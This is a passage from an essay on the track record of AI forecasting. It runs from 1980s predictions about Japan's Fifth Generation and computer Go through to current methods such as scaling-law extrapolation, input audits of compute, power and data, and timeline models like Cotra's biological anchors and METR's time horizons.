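McCarthy made the best prediction of the 1980s in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), about a book that urged America to compete with Japan's Fifth Generation project. He had little doubt that the project could build parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. But he thought that giving computers common sense required scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance", so he did not expect it within the planned ten years.

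To check, McCarthy asked on a visit to ICOT, the project's institute in Tokyo, who was working on common sense, and was told that no one was. The staff were engineers on three-year loans from computer companies, which he thought was a poor arrangement for that kind of research. The project met its target for speed but produced no widely used knowledge systems, and McCarthy was right about both outcomes. He was also right about the ten years, without having to guess when the discoveries would come.

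The following year Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened a panel at the main American AI conference. (John McDermott, the author of XCON, was also on the panel.) The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), begins with the "deep unease" Drew McDermott saw among experienced researchers. In his worst case for the next five years, as reported in Communications of the ACM, self-driving vehicles fail, the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, companies lose interest, funding disappears and people rename their projects to avoid the term AI.

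Much of this had happened by the end of the decade, although the Japanese government paid for two more years of work after the project ended. McDermott blamed excessive expectations and did not name a missing technical ingredient. He also called the scenario unlikely, so it would be generous to count it as a successful forecast. It was mainly useful as a list of events to watch for.

### The right date for Go and the wrong method

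*To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997) appeared soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. In it, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. His evidence was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, called brute-force search worthless for the game. The reporter thought a good program would have to recognise subtle patterns and draw on something like intuition.

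They were broadly right about what was missing, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years later. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," Hut admitted that year, in an article that Deccan Herald reprinted. The weakness of Go programs in 1997 was good evidence of how much they had to improve, but not of how long that would take.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, made the opposite mistake. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that the same intensive search Deep Blue used could produce a world-champion Go machine within ten years, and he set out the calculation.

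The first problem was the number of moves. Hsu planned to combine alpha-beta pruning with null-move pruning, in which the program runs a shallow search as if it had passed its turn and stops examining that line if its position still looks good. He thought the two methods together would reduce the effective number of choices to about the fourth root of the actual number. For 200 moves that is 3.8, less than the 6.2 that alpha-beta pruning alone gives for the 38 moves of a typical chess position. The second problem was scoring. For each position it scored, the program might have to search up to a million more to find out which stones were safe.

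A machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue could do this. Hsu expected a factor of 100 each from better chips, using hundreds of them together, and ten years of Moore's law.

Go programmers discussed the article on a mailing list, in a thread starting with Shriver's *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (2007). Some had already tried null-move pruning, and their results cast doubt on an important step in Hsu's calculation. Erik van der Werf found that it shrank the search but consistently made his program weaker, and Magnus Persson's program searched deeper without becoming stronger. Threats in Go can take many moves to develop, so a shallow search easily misses them.

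Hsu also had a hunch that Monte Carlo methods would not matter much on the full board, though they had done well on the small one. Don Dailey replied on the list that they were the most likely way forward, but another member agreed with Hsu. Terry McIntyre wondered whether a program that predicted professionals' moves could narrow the search, and Rémi Coulom answered that his program Crazy Stone already did this. AlphaGo's policy network later did it much better.

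AlphaGo arrived on Hsu's schedule, about eight and a half years after the article. Google Research's *AlphaGo* credits general machine learning, which Hsu's plan did not include. Hsu had wanted to examine a million times as many positions per second as Deep Blue, but DeepMind reported that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Faster and cheaper chips also made it possible to train AlphaGo, so Hsu's date was not pure luck. But anyone who had invested in his method would probably have been disappointed.

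Knowing the winning approach well did not necessarily help people predict when it would succeed. In 2014 Coulom guessed that a program would need perhaps ten years to beat a professional without a handicap, and added that he didn't like making predictions. A program did so in less than two years.

### Moravec's forecast from hardware

Moravec relied on a trend in prices when he predicted in 1998 that affordable machines would match the human brain by the 2020s. He estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes about a billion operations per second, then scaled this up by the brain's volume to get 100 trillion for the whole brain.

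Moravec recalls that he started with this estimate at one trillion operations per second in the early 1970s, based on the number of switching operations in the brain, and raised it to 10 trillion in the mid-1980s. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in ten years, but by the end of the decade he was hoping for a supercomputer in about twenty. Nobody provided the money, so neither forecast had a fair test.

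Moravec's forecast for cheap machines was fairly accurate. He expected a $1,000 computer to perform 100 trillion operations per second by about 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600 (about $900 in 1998 dollars), can perform around 83 trillion floating-point operations per second at its peak.

But his figure covers only running a mind, and someone also has to create the program. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10^26 operations. A machine performing 100 trillion operations per second would take over 30,000 years to do that many. AI systems did become very capable in the 2020s, but developers trained them in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

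Moravec's own account includes another warning against relying on hardware alone. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and reached 10 trillion operations per second. By his estimate from the 1980s, that was enough for a human mind, but no one had a program that could use the machine to produce one. McCarthy had joked that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs worth two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec could use the trend in computer prices to predict when enough computing power would be available, but there was no similar trend for predicting breakthroughs.

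### Limits that gave way

McCarthy, who was accurate about Japan, was wrong about chess. In his reply to Lighthill, published in 1974, he wrote that master-level play would require more than better search methods. Programs would have to recognise the patterns behind chess ideas, and probably break a position into smaller problems. Deep Blue beat the world champion without doing much of either. McCarthy also bet £250 that chess programs would improve much faster by 1978 than they did. He lost when the chess master David Levy, who had taken the other side of the bet, beat that year's best program.

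Hsu describes how beliefs of this kind held computer chess back. From the late 1940s to the late 1970s, most researchers thought a program should consider only the moves a person would find meaningful. Then David Slate and Larry Atkins wrote a program that examined every legal move. They thought it played at Class C, the level of a typical keen tournament player. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament for Class A players, who normally beat Class C players nine times out of ten. Researchers had decided that programs needed human-like judgement before anyone had properly tested whether more computing power would be enough.

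Something similar happened with neural networks. Elaine Rich's dismissal of networks that start from random connections was a fair summary of the results in 1983, but such networks were reading digits six years later. In November 2024, some critics of language models said the models had reached a limit, shortly before reasoning models began to solve problems that earlier models could not.

Each of these cases involved a real difficulty. The mistake was to assume that only one particular solution would work, or that a solution was a long way off. A claim that the current method has stopped improving is much easier to support than a claim about what every future method must contain.

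### Why the examples give no hit rate

| Prediction | Named the missing complement? | Gave a checkable sign? | Right about timing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960, translation | Yes, knowledge of the world | Yes, a test sentence | Right for decades, but no date |
| Dreyfus, 1965, AI in general | Partly, brain-like processing | No | No date |
| Lighthill, 1973, AI in general | Partly, detailed knowledge of each problem | Yes, several tasks | Yes for general systems, no for handwriting and speech |
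| McCarthy, 1974, chess | No, recognition of chess ideas | Yes, master-level play | No date |
| McCarthy, 1983, Fifth Generation | Yes, discoveries about common sense | Yes, nobody was working on them | Yes |
| Drew McDermott, 1984, AI boom | No | Yes, a list of events | Mostly, but he called it unlikely |
| Hut, 1997, Go | No, though others in the same article did | Yes, a win over humans | No, about 80 years too late |
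| Moravec, 1998, human-level machines | Only compute | Yes, speed and price | Yes for hardware |
| Hsu, 2007, Go | No, faster search | Yes, a champion-level program | Yes |

This table can't show how often forecasters were right, because people remember predictions for being strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong. Suppose forecasters make 1,000 predictions and 100 come true. If people remember half of the correct predictions and 2% of the others, they will remember 50 hits and 18 misses. The forecasters will seem to have been right 74% of the time, rather than 10%. If people enjoy retelling failures more, the forecasters will seem less accurate than they were.

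Warnings without dates are also hard to judge because they can never be proved wrong. A critic who says every year that AI is about to hit a limit will have predicted every stall. It is unclear how to count Lighthill, whose report was right about general systems and wrong about handwriting.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh sorted predictions by type, because a date, a plan and a philosophical argument need different tests, and then examined some well-known cases in detail. They judged Dreyfus favourably because he had seen real problems in 1960s AI that most researchers in the field had missed. Overall, however, they found experts too confident and their dates for human-level AI unreliable. They thought explicit models did better than expert judgement and recommended wider margins of uncertainty for every kind of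 prediction.

Moravec's price curve supports their preference for models, at least for hardware. Hsu's calculation supports it less clearly, because it was explicit and gave the right date, but one of its main steps had already failed when other programmers tried it. The case studies are also selective, as memory is, because Armstrong and his colleagues chose famous predictions. To measure a hit rate, someone would have to collect every prediction from a given period, including the dull and forgotten ones, and decide how to score each before looking at what happened.

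## Can current forecasts detect the next bottleneck?

Forecasters can now often tell when a method has stopped gaining from compute, and they can warn early of shortages in inputs they already track, such as electricity. They are much worse at predicting what will end a stall, or when. Their methods are still better than most of the predictions people remember, because they produce numbers that others can check. Some forecasters extend a curve or estimate where it will level off. Others add up the inputs that future training runs will need, or build a model that gives a date.

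### Extending a curve

The simplest way to forecast a larger model's results is to train several small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it. This works fairly well for loss. But people use language models for particular tasks, and a task score may not follow the loss.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, scores improved along a simple, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). Scores on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit a curve or showed no trend.

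Small changes to an experiment could also change the result. Scores on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another that had fewer answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, which uses yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in a study with a wider range of losses. A forecaster who saw only the narrow range could easily have reported a plateau. The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may make tasks easier to predict.

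Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, tried to handle irregular curves by joining several simple ones smoothly together. With one join, or "break", their formula is

y = a + bx^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error, x is the compute or other input, d is the position of the break and f sets how gradual it is. Far below d, the last factor is almost exactly 1, and the error above the floor a falls as x^(−c₀). Far above d, the exponent changes from c₀ to c₀ + c₁. If c₀ is 0.3 and c₁ is −0.3, the curve goes flat after the break.

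This formula extrapolated better than all four older formulas it was compared with on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. Its forecasts can still be inaccurate, and it usually needs data from near the break or beyond it. When Caballero's team trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. The team could predict the rest of the curve only when they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data from 415 examples upwards.

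In the formula, if f is 0.1 and x is a tenth of d, then (x/d)^(1/f) is 10^(−10). The coming break therefore changes the curve by less than one part in a billion, which no experiment could measure. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that single-curve forecasts are inherently uncertain, even those that allow for breaks. A range of curves represents that uncertainty better than a single curve, but it can't locate a sharp break that hasn't yet measurably affected the data.

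A break in the trend can also mean faster progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score on its index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, so extrapolating from them would have predicted less than half the progress that followed.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, accepts that extrapolation only works for tasks on which AI has already begun to improve. One of its examples of a task with little improvement was proving a substantial new theorem without human help. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Epoch AI had not ruled this out, but it could not use extrapolation to predict when it would happen.

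Curve extrapolation would have detected the long plateau on the first ARC-AGI puzzles. But it would then have predicted a continued plateau in 2024, when the record rose from about 34% to 88%.

### Estimating a ceiling

If returns are already shrinking, a forecaster can try to estimate where they will end. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for language models that learn from problems with checkable answers. They described the share of attempts a model gets right, R, as an S-shaped function of training compute, C:

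R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. To fit the curve, the researchers tried every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each with 100 values of C_mid. They found the best B for each pair, then kept the combination closest to the data. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores are less regular.

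In their largest test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Using data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, they estimated a ceiling of 0.645. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and a fit to all the data gave a ceiling of 0.655. The difference is within the margin of error of 0.02 suggested by three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, so the forecast was consistent with the later estimate.

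The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law, the usual formula for loss, gave a ceiling of 1.0 on the same data, which would mean that the model eventually solved every problem. Leaving out more of the early data lowered that estimate to 0.74. The S-curve's estimate was much more stable, although the researchers' search could not return a ceiling above 0.80.

A test that only doubles the compute is also fairly easy to pass. The table shows two imaginary runs with B = 1.7. One can gain at most 20 percentage points and has its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other can gain up to 40 and has its midpoint at 15,000.

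| GPU-hours | Gain so far, ceiling of 20 points | Gain so far, ceiling of 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3,000 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| 30,000 | 17.3 | 30.6 |
| 100,000 | 19.6 | 38.5 |

At 3,000 GPU-hours the two runs differ by about a tenth of a point, which ordinary noise would hide, even though one run's ceiling is twice the other's. When compute C is far below the midpoint C_mid, the gain is close to (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B, so a curve with a higher ceiling A and a later midpoint fits the data equally well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and for most of its runs it fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead of this curve.

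Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two training runs. Both usually matched the data almost perfectly. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute as in the fitted portion. The run that trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included some programming problems levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. The quality of the earlier fits had not shown which would happen. Both formulas were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

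Longer extrapolations are rarer. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) checks its laws' predictions at ten to a hundred times the compute used to fit them. The laws were accurate, but in Craftax, a survival game, the best result for each amount of compute did not follow a single straight line throughout training.

Even a correct ceiling applies only to one training setup. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, their estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The formula also assumes that training stays stable, but the researchers' original method began to break down after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

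A formula with a ceiling would have fit the chess endgame results of Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko well, since play improved with deeper search and then levelled off. It would have given a separate ceiling for each level of error in the evaluation function, but it would not have shown that a better evaluation function could raise the ceiling, because it has no term for the quality of the evaluation function.

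### Counting the inputs

In an input audit, a forecaster lists what a large training run needs and estimates how much of each input will be available by a certain date. The scarcest input sets the limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) did this for four possible constraints:

| Constraint | Largest training run possible by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
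| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last constraint arises because a network has to finish one training step before starting the next, so extra chips eventually stop making a run faster. Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be possible, limited first by power and then by chips. It did not try to predict whether companies would pay for one.

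The data row follows from the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations. Since N is D/20, that equals 0.3D², so a run of 2 × 10^29 operations needs about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030, after allowing for repeated text, images, video and differences in quality. At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, 820 trillion tokens is more than 600 trillion words. The indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text in 2024. Even if it grows by half by 2030, as Epoch AI expected, developers would need most of it, or another source.

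The need for data grows only with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, data has to grow about 2.2-fold. According to *AI in 2030*, training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, but good human-written text may run out before 2030. Epoch AI expects developers to fill the gap with other media and synthetic data, including model-generated solutions to problems that a computer can check. That is the weakest assumption in the audit, because synthetic data is less proven on tasks that a computer can't check.

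Nobody can score the forecast until 2030, but several of its assumptions can already be checked. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the fourfold Epoch AI assumed. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Reaching the forecast's 2 × 10^29 would take a 400-fold increase, or about 4.5-fold a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. Companies no longer publish most of these figures, so a larger run may already have happened.

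Data center construction is keeping pace with the computing needs of the projected run. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit. If each H100 can perform at most 10^15 operations per second and developers use a third of that, the site could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Seven more doublings by the end of 2030 would provide more than enough capacity for the projected run.

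Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute after 2018. Epoch AI thinks this growth could slow after 2027 as runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips at once.

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because each uses only a small share of the total. In 2025, the largest run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it was running. If training grows fivefold a year and the supply 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 100% around the end of 2030. Training growth would have to slow before then, because no company will get every chip. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and Epoch AI found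 that OpenAI's share was growing.

The audit may have underestimated how much power serving customers would take away from training. It assumed that the company with the most power could devote up to 80% of it, or about 8 gigawatts, to one training run. The projected run would need 6. Epoch AI later estimated that the power was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the largest run gets a third of the power instead of 80%, it would have about 3.3 gigawatts and be roughly half the projected size.

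Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold, though it called these estimates highly uncertain. In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Raw computing power is therefore a poor guide to how many customers companies can serve. There is still a shortage, however. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers still wanted more.

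An input audit would have revealed Moravec's 1-MIPS stall, because anyone could have looked up the speed of the computers in AI laboratories. It would also have revealed the shortage of labelled photographs before ImageNet. It would probably have missed the trouble with very deep networks in 2015, because nobody could have listed skip connections as an input before knowing they were needed. An audit can also make a temporary shortage look permanent. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a recent pause in the growth of pretraining to a lack of GPUs and to the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. An audit would show only the GPU shortage.

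### Models that give a date

Timeline models estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, first uses comparisons with biology to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations while a person grows up, and the evolution of all nervous systems may have taken about 10^41. The model then estimates when someone will be able to afford enough compute, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets.

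Those two figures differ by a factor of 10^17. At fivefold growth a year, getting from one to the other would take about 24 years, so the forecast date depends heavily on how much weight each comparison gets. In 2020, Cotra's median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Ben Garfinkel had already written in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2019) that an argument of this kind must estimate the compute required, show that this much will be available before growth slows, and show that having it would be nearly enough. He thought it very hard to make a convincing case for all three. The last step fails if something else that AI needs is missing. Cotra's model includes steady progress in algorithms, and she set aside a 10% chance that all her estimates of the compute needed were too low, but the model has no separate term for a discovery that might not come.

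Garfinkel also pointed out that news of fast growth in compute can be discouraging. If compute has grown faster than people thought, the AI progress they saw took more compute than they believed. Fast growth is also harder to sustain. Both points apply to any timeline model that depends on the trend in compute.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) adds bottlenecks between tasks. AI takes over tasks one by one as its effective training compute grows, and the tasks that still need people limit total output. In a formula like the one for compute and data, with r = −0.5, automating half of all tasks can at most quadruple output, even if AI does its half infinitely fast. Automating 90% raises that limit to 100-fold. The model therefore represents tasks that remain difficult well, but it assumes that enough effective compute will eventually automate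 each of them, which might not happen if the objective is wrong.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its own model in December 2025. It estimates how AI that writes code speeds up AI research, and it includes two possible limits on that effect. Coding labour and compute for experiments can only partly replace each other, and researchers also need "research taste", the group's term for the ability to choose good experiments. The model doesn't treat training data as a separate stock that could run out.

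METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, relies on a much simpler trend. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it recorded how long skilled people took on a set of mostly software tasks. It then found each AI system's "time horizon", the length of task that the system completes half the time. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was about an hour for the best model in early 2025.

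| Model | What drives progress | Complements with their own term | Complements it assumes will arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Affordable training compute | Algorithms, as a steady trend | Data and suitable objectives |
| Davidson | Effective training compute | Tasks that still need people | Whatever each task needs besides compute |
| AI Futures | Automated AI research | Experiment compute, research taste | Data |
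| METR | The calendar | None | All of them |

Extrapolating METR's trend assumes that whatever has allowed steady progress so far will keep coming when needed. There is some reason to assume this, since progress stayed steady through the switch from larger base models to reasoning. But the trend would give no warning if growth in compute slowed.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to add that warning in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They argue that growth in the time horizon should be proportional to growth in compute, partly because researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. If growth in training compute had slowed in early 2025 from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, it would have been 57% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale, and the time horizon would double about every 12 months instead of every seven. Going from an hour to a month of full-time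 work takes about 7.4 doublings, so AI would reach a one-month time horizon in late 2032 instead of mid-2029.

Whitfill and his colleagues found a larger delay when they used OpenAI's own compute projections. AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Their model excludes the possibility that AI research speeds itself up without more compute, which is one of the main points forecasters disagree on.

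None of these models has a long enough record to show how often its forecasts are right, but we can imagine applying them to expert systems in 1983. Cotra's approach would have estimated when hardware would be fast enough, much as DARPA's plan did. METR's would have extrapolated from the early programs' progress. Davidson's comes closest to catching the bottleneck, because interviewing specialists took most of the time and nobody had automated it. However, it could have caught this only if someone had included interviews in the model.

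### Could more researchers make up for less compute?

How much a compute shortage matters depends on whether research labour can replace compute, and the available estimates differ widely. Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same 27 observations and got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 from the first and almost zero from the second. Suppose that AI provides a thousand times as much research labour, that compute stays fixed and that the two have equal weight. Research would then go about 330 times as fast if the elasticity were 2.58, but no faster if it were zero.

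Josephson looked for evidence in the history of language models. Three improvements that work at any size, including a better way of representing word order, together gave a small model a 3.5-fold gain in compute efficiency. The transformer and methods derived from it gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of past gains depended on scale. If that continues, researchers without large computers will have trouble finding the best ideas, however many of them there are.

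Davidson replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson thinks Davidson overlooks how much "small" experiments have grown, since leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips for one. Experiments of that size could explain how algorithms kept improving, but that explanation also weakens the claim that researchers need full-sized runs.

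DeepSeek's experience can support either the view that better methods reduce the need for compute or the view that large-scale compute is still necessary. The Chinese company trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used about 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Better methods clearly replaced a great deal of compute. But Josephson points out that the most useful of those methods work best at large scale, so DeepSeek still needed a large computer to benefit from them.

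### A back-test on Go in 2000

Go offers a fair test of what a careful forecaster could have learned from a flat curve. Imagine someone in 2000 who plots the strength of Go programs against compute. At a doubling every two years, processors had become about 90 times as fast since the first Ing tournament in 1987. At the rate for chess, that would have added about 470 rating points. According to the British Go Association, the best Go programs gained little or nothing from faster processors, so the line for any one program would have been close to flat. (Nobody seems to have measured this properly, so the plot is a reconstruction.)

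The forecaster now tries to predict when a program will beat a champion. Suppose the gap between them is 2,000 points, a made-up but plausible figure, and hardware keeps improving at the same pace.

| Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | Years to close the gap | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,330 | 3330 |
| 50 | 266 | 2266 |
| 100 | 133 | 2133 |
| 242, as in chess | 55 | 2055 |

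A computer first beat a top Go professional in an even match in 2016. Small errors in the estimated rate of improvement shift the forecast by centuries, and even assuming the rate at which chess programs improved would have put the date almost 40 years too late. Piet Hut's guess of a hundred years or more was reasonable for someone who expected Go programs to keep improving in the same way.

The flat line would still have been useful, because it showed that buying faster computers was a poor way to improve the existing programs. To find out why, the forecaster needed to compare small-board Go with chess. Small-board Go has fewer positions, but programs still played it badly. This suggested that the evaluation function was the bottleneck, as Bouzy and Cazenave argued a year later.

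A forecaster who knew the bottleneck would still not have known what would remove it. In 2000, a better evaluation function might have come from more hand-written patterns, from neural networks or from random games. The forecaster could have learned a little more by running a program of each kind at several speeds. A program based on random games might have played better at higher speeds, because extra speed makes its estimates more accurate, while still losing to the leading programs.

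A rising line for random games in 2000 would have justified funding more research on them, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting AlphaGo's arrival. Programmers still needed Monte Carlo tree search, developed in 2006, and then a learned evaluation function.

### What Patel and Erdil think is scarce

In November 2026, forecasters with access to much the same evidence still disagreed by a decade or more. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

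Patel used to think the bottleneck was learning on the job. *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) argued that language models could not build up experience as an employee does, and that this would limit their economic value. The new forecast implies that the bottleneck is research labour and that AI will soon supply plenty of it. If so, AI systems could do the research on continual learning and any other missing method.

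Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. He had explained his general view in *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines* (2025). He thinks that research needs compute for experiments and data from the real world, and that many extra researchers would soon run short of both.

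The two dates are for slightly different events. AI could match the best experts in every field years before it took over all work, because companies would still have to build robots and reorganise. This explains some of the gap between 2030 and 2040, but not the disagreement about AI research itself.

Epoch AI's analysts place more weight on compute. *AI in 2030* treats better algorithms mainly as ways to use more compute, and expects progress to continue as long as investment does. It lists chip or energy shortages, a loss of investor confidence, and strict regulation as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. It also acknowledges that AI could improve faster than it predicts if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck.

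AI's work in mathematics is strong evidence that it can do difficult research, but mathematics is a favourable case for Patel's argument because a computer can check a formal proof easily and little is lost when an attempt fails. Testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment. This gives Erdil's view some support, although AI researchers could also become much better at choosing experiments and learning from small ones.

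A laboratory could test part of the disagreement by holding compute for experiments fixed while increasing the amount of research its AI researchers do. If training methods kept improving faster, research labour would have been the scarcer input. If improvement soon levelled off and resumed when the laboratory added compute, Erdil would be closer to the truth. The test would have to include large models, because methods that look useless on small models sometimes provide the largest gains on large ones.
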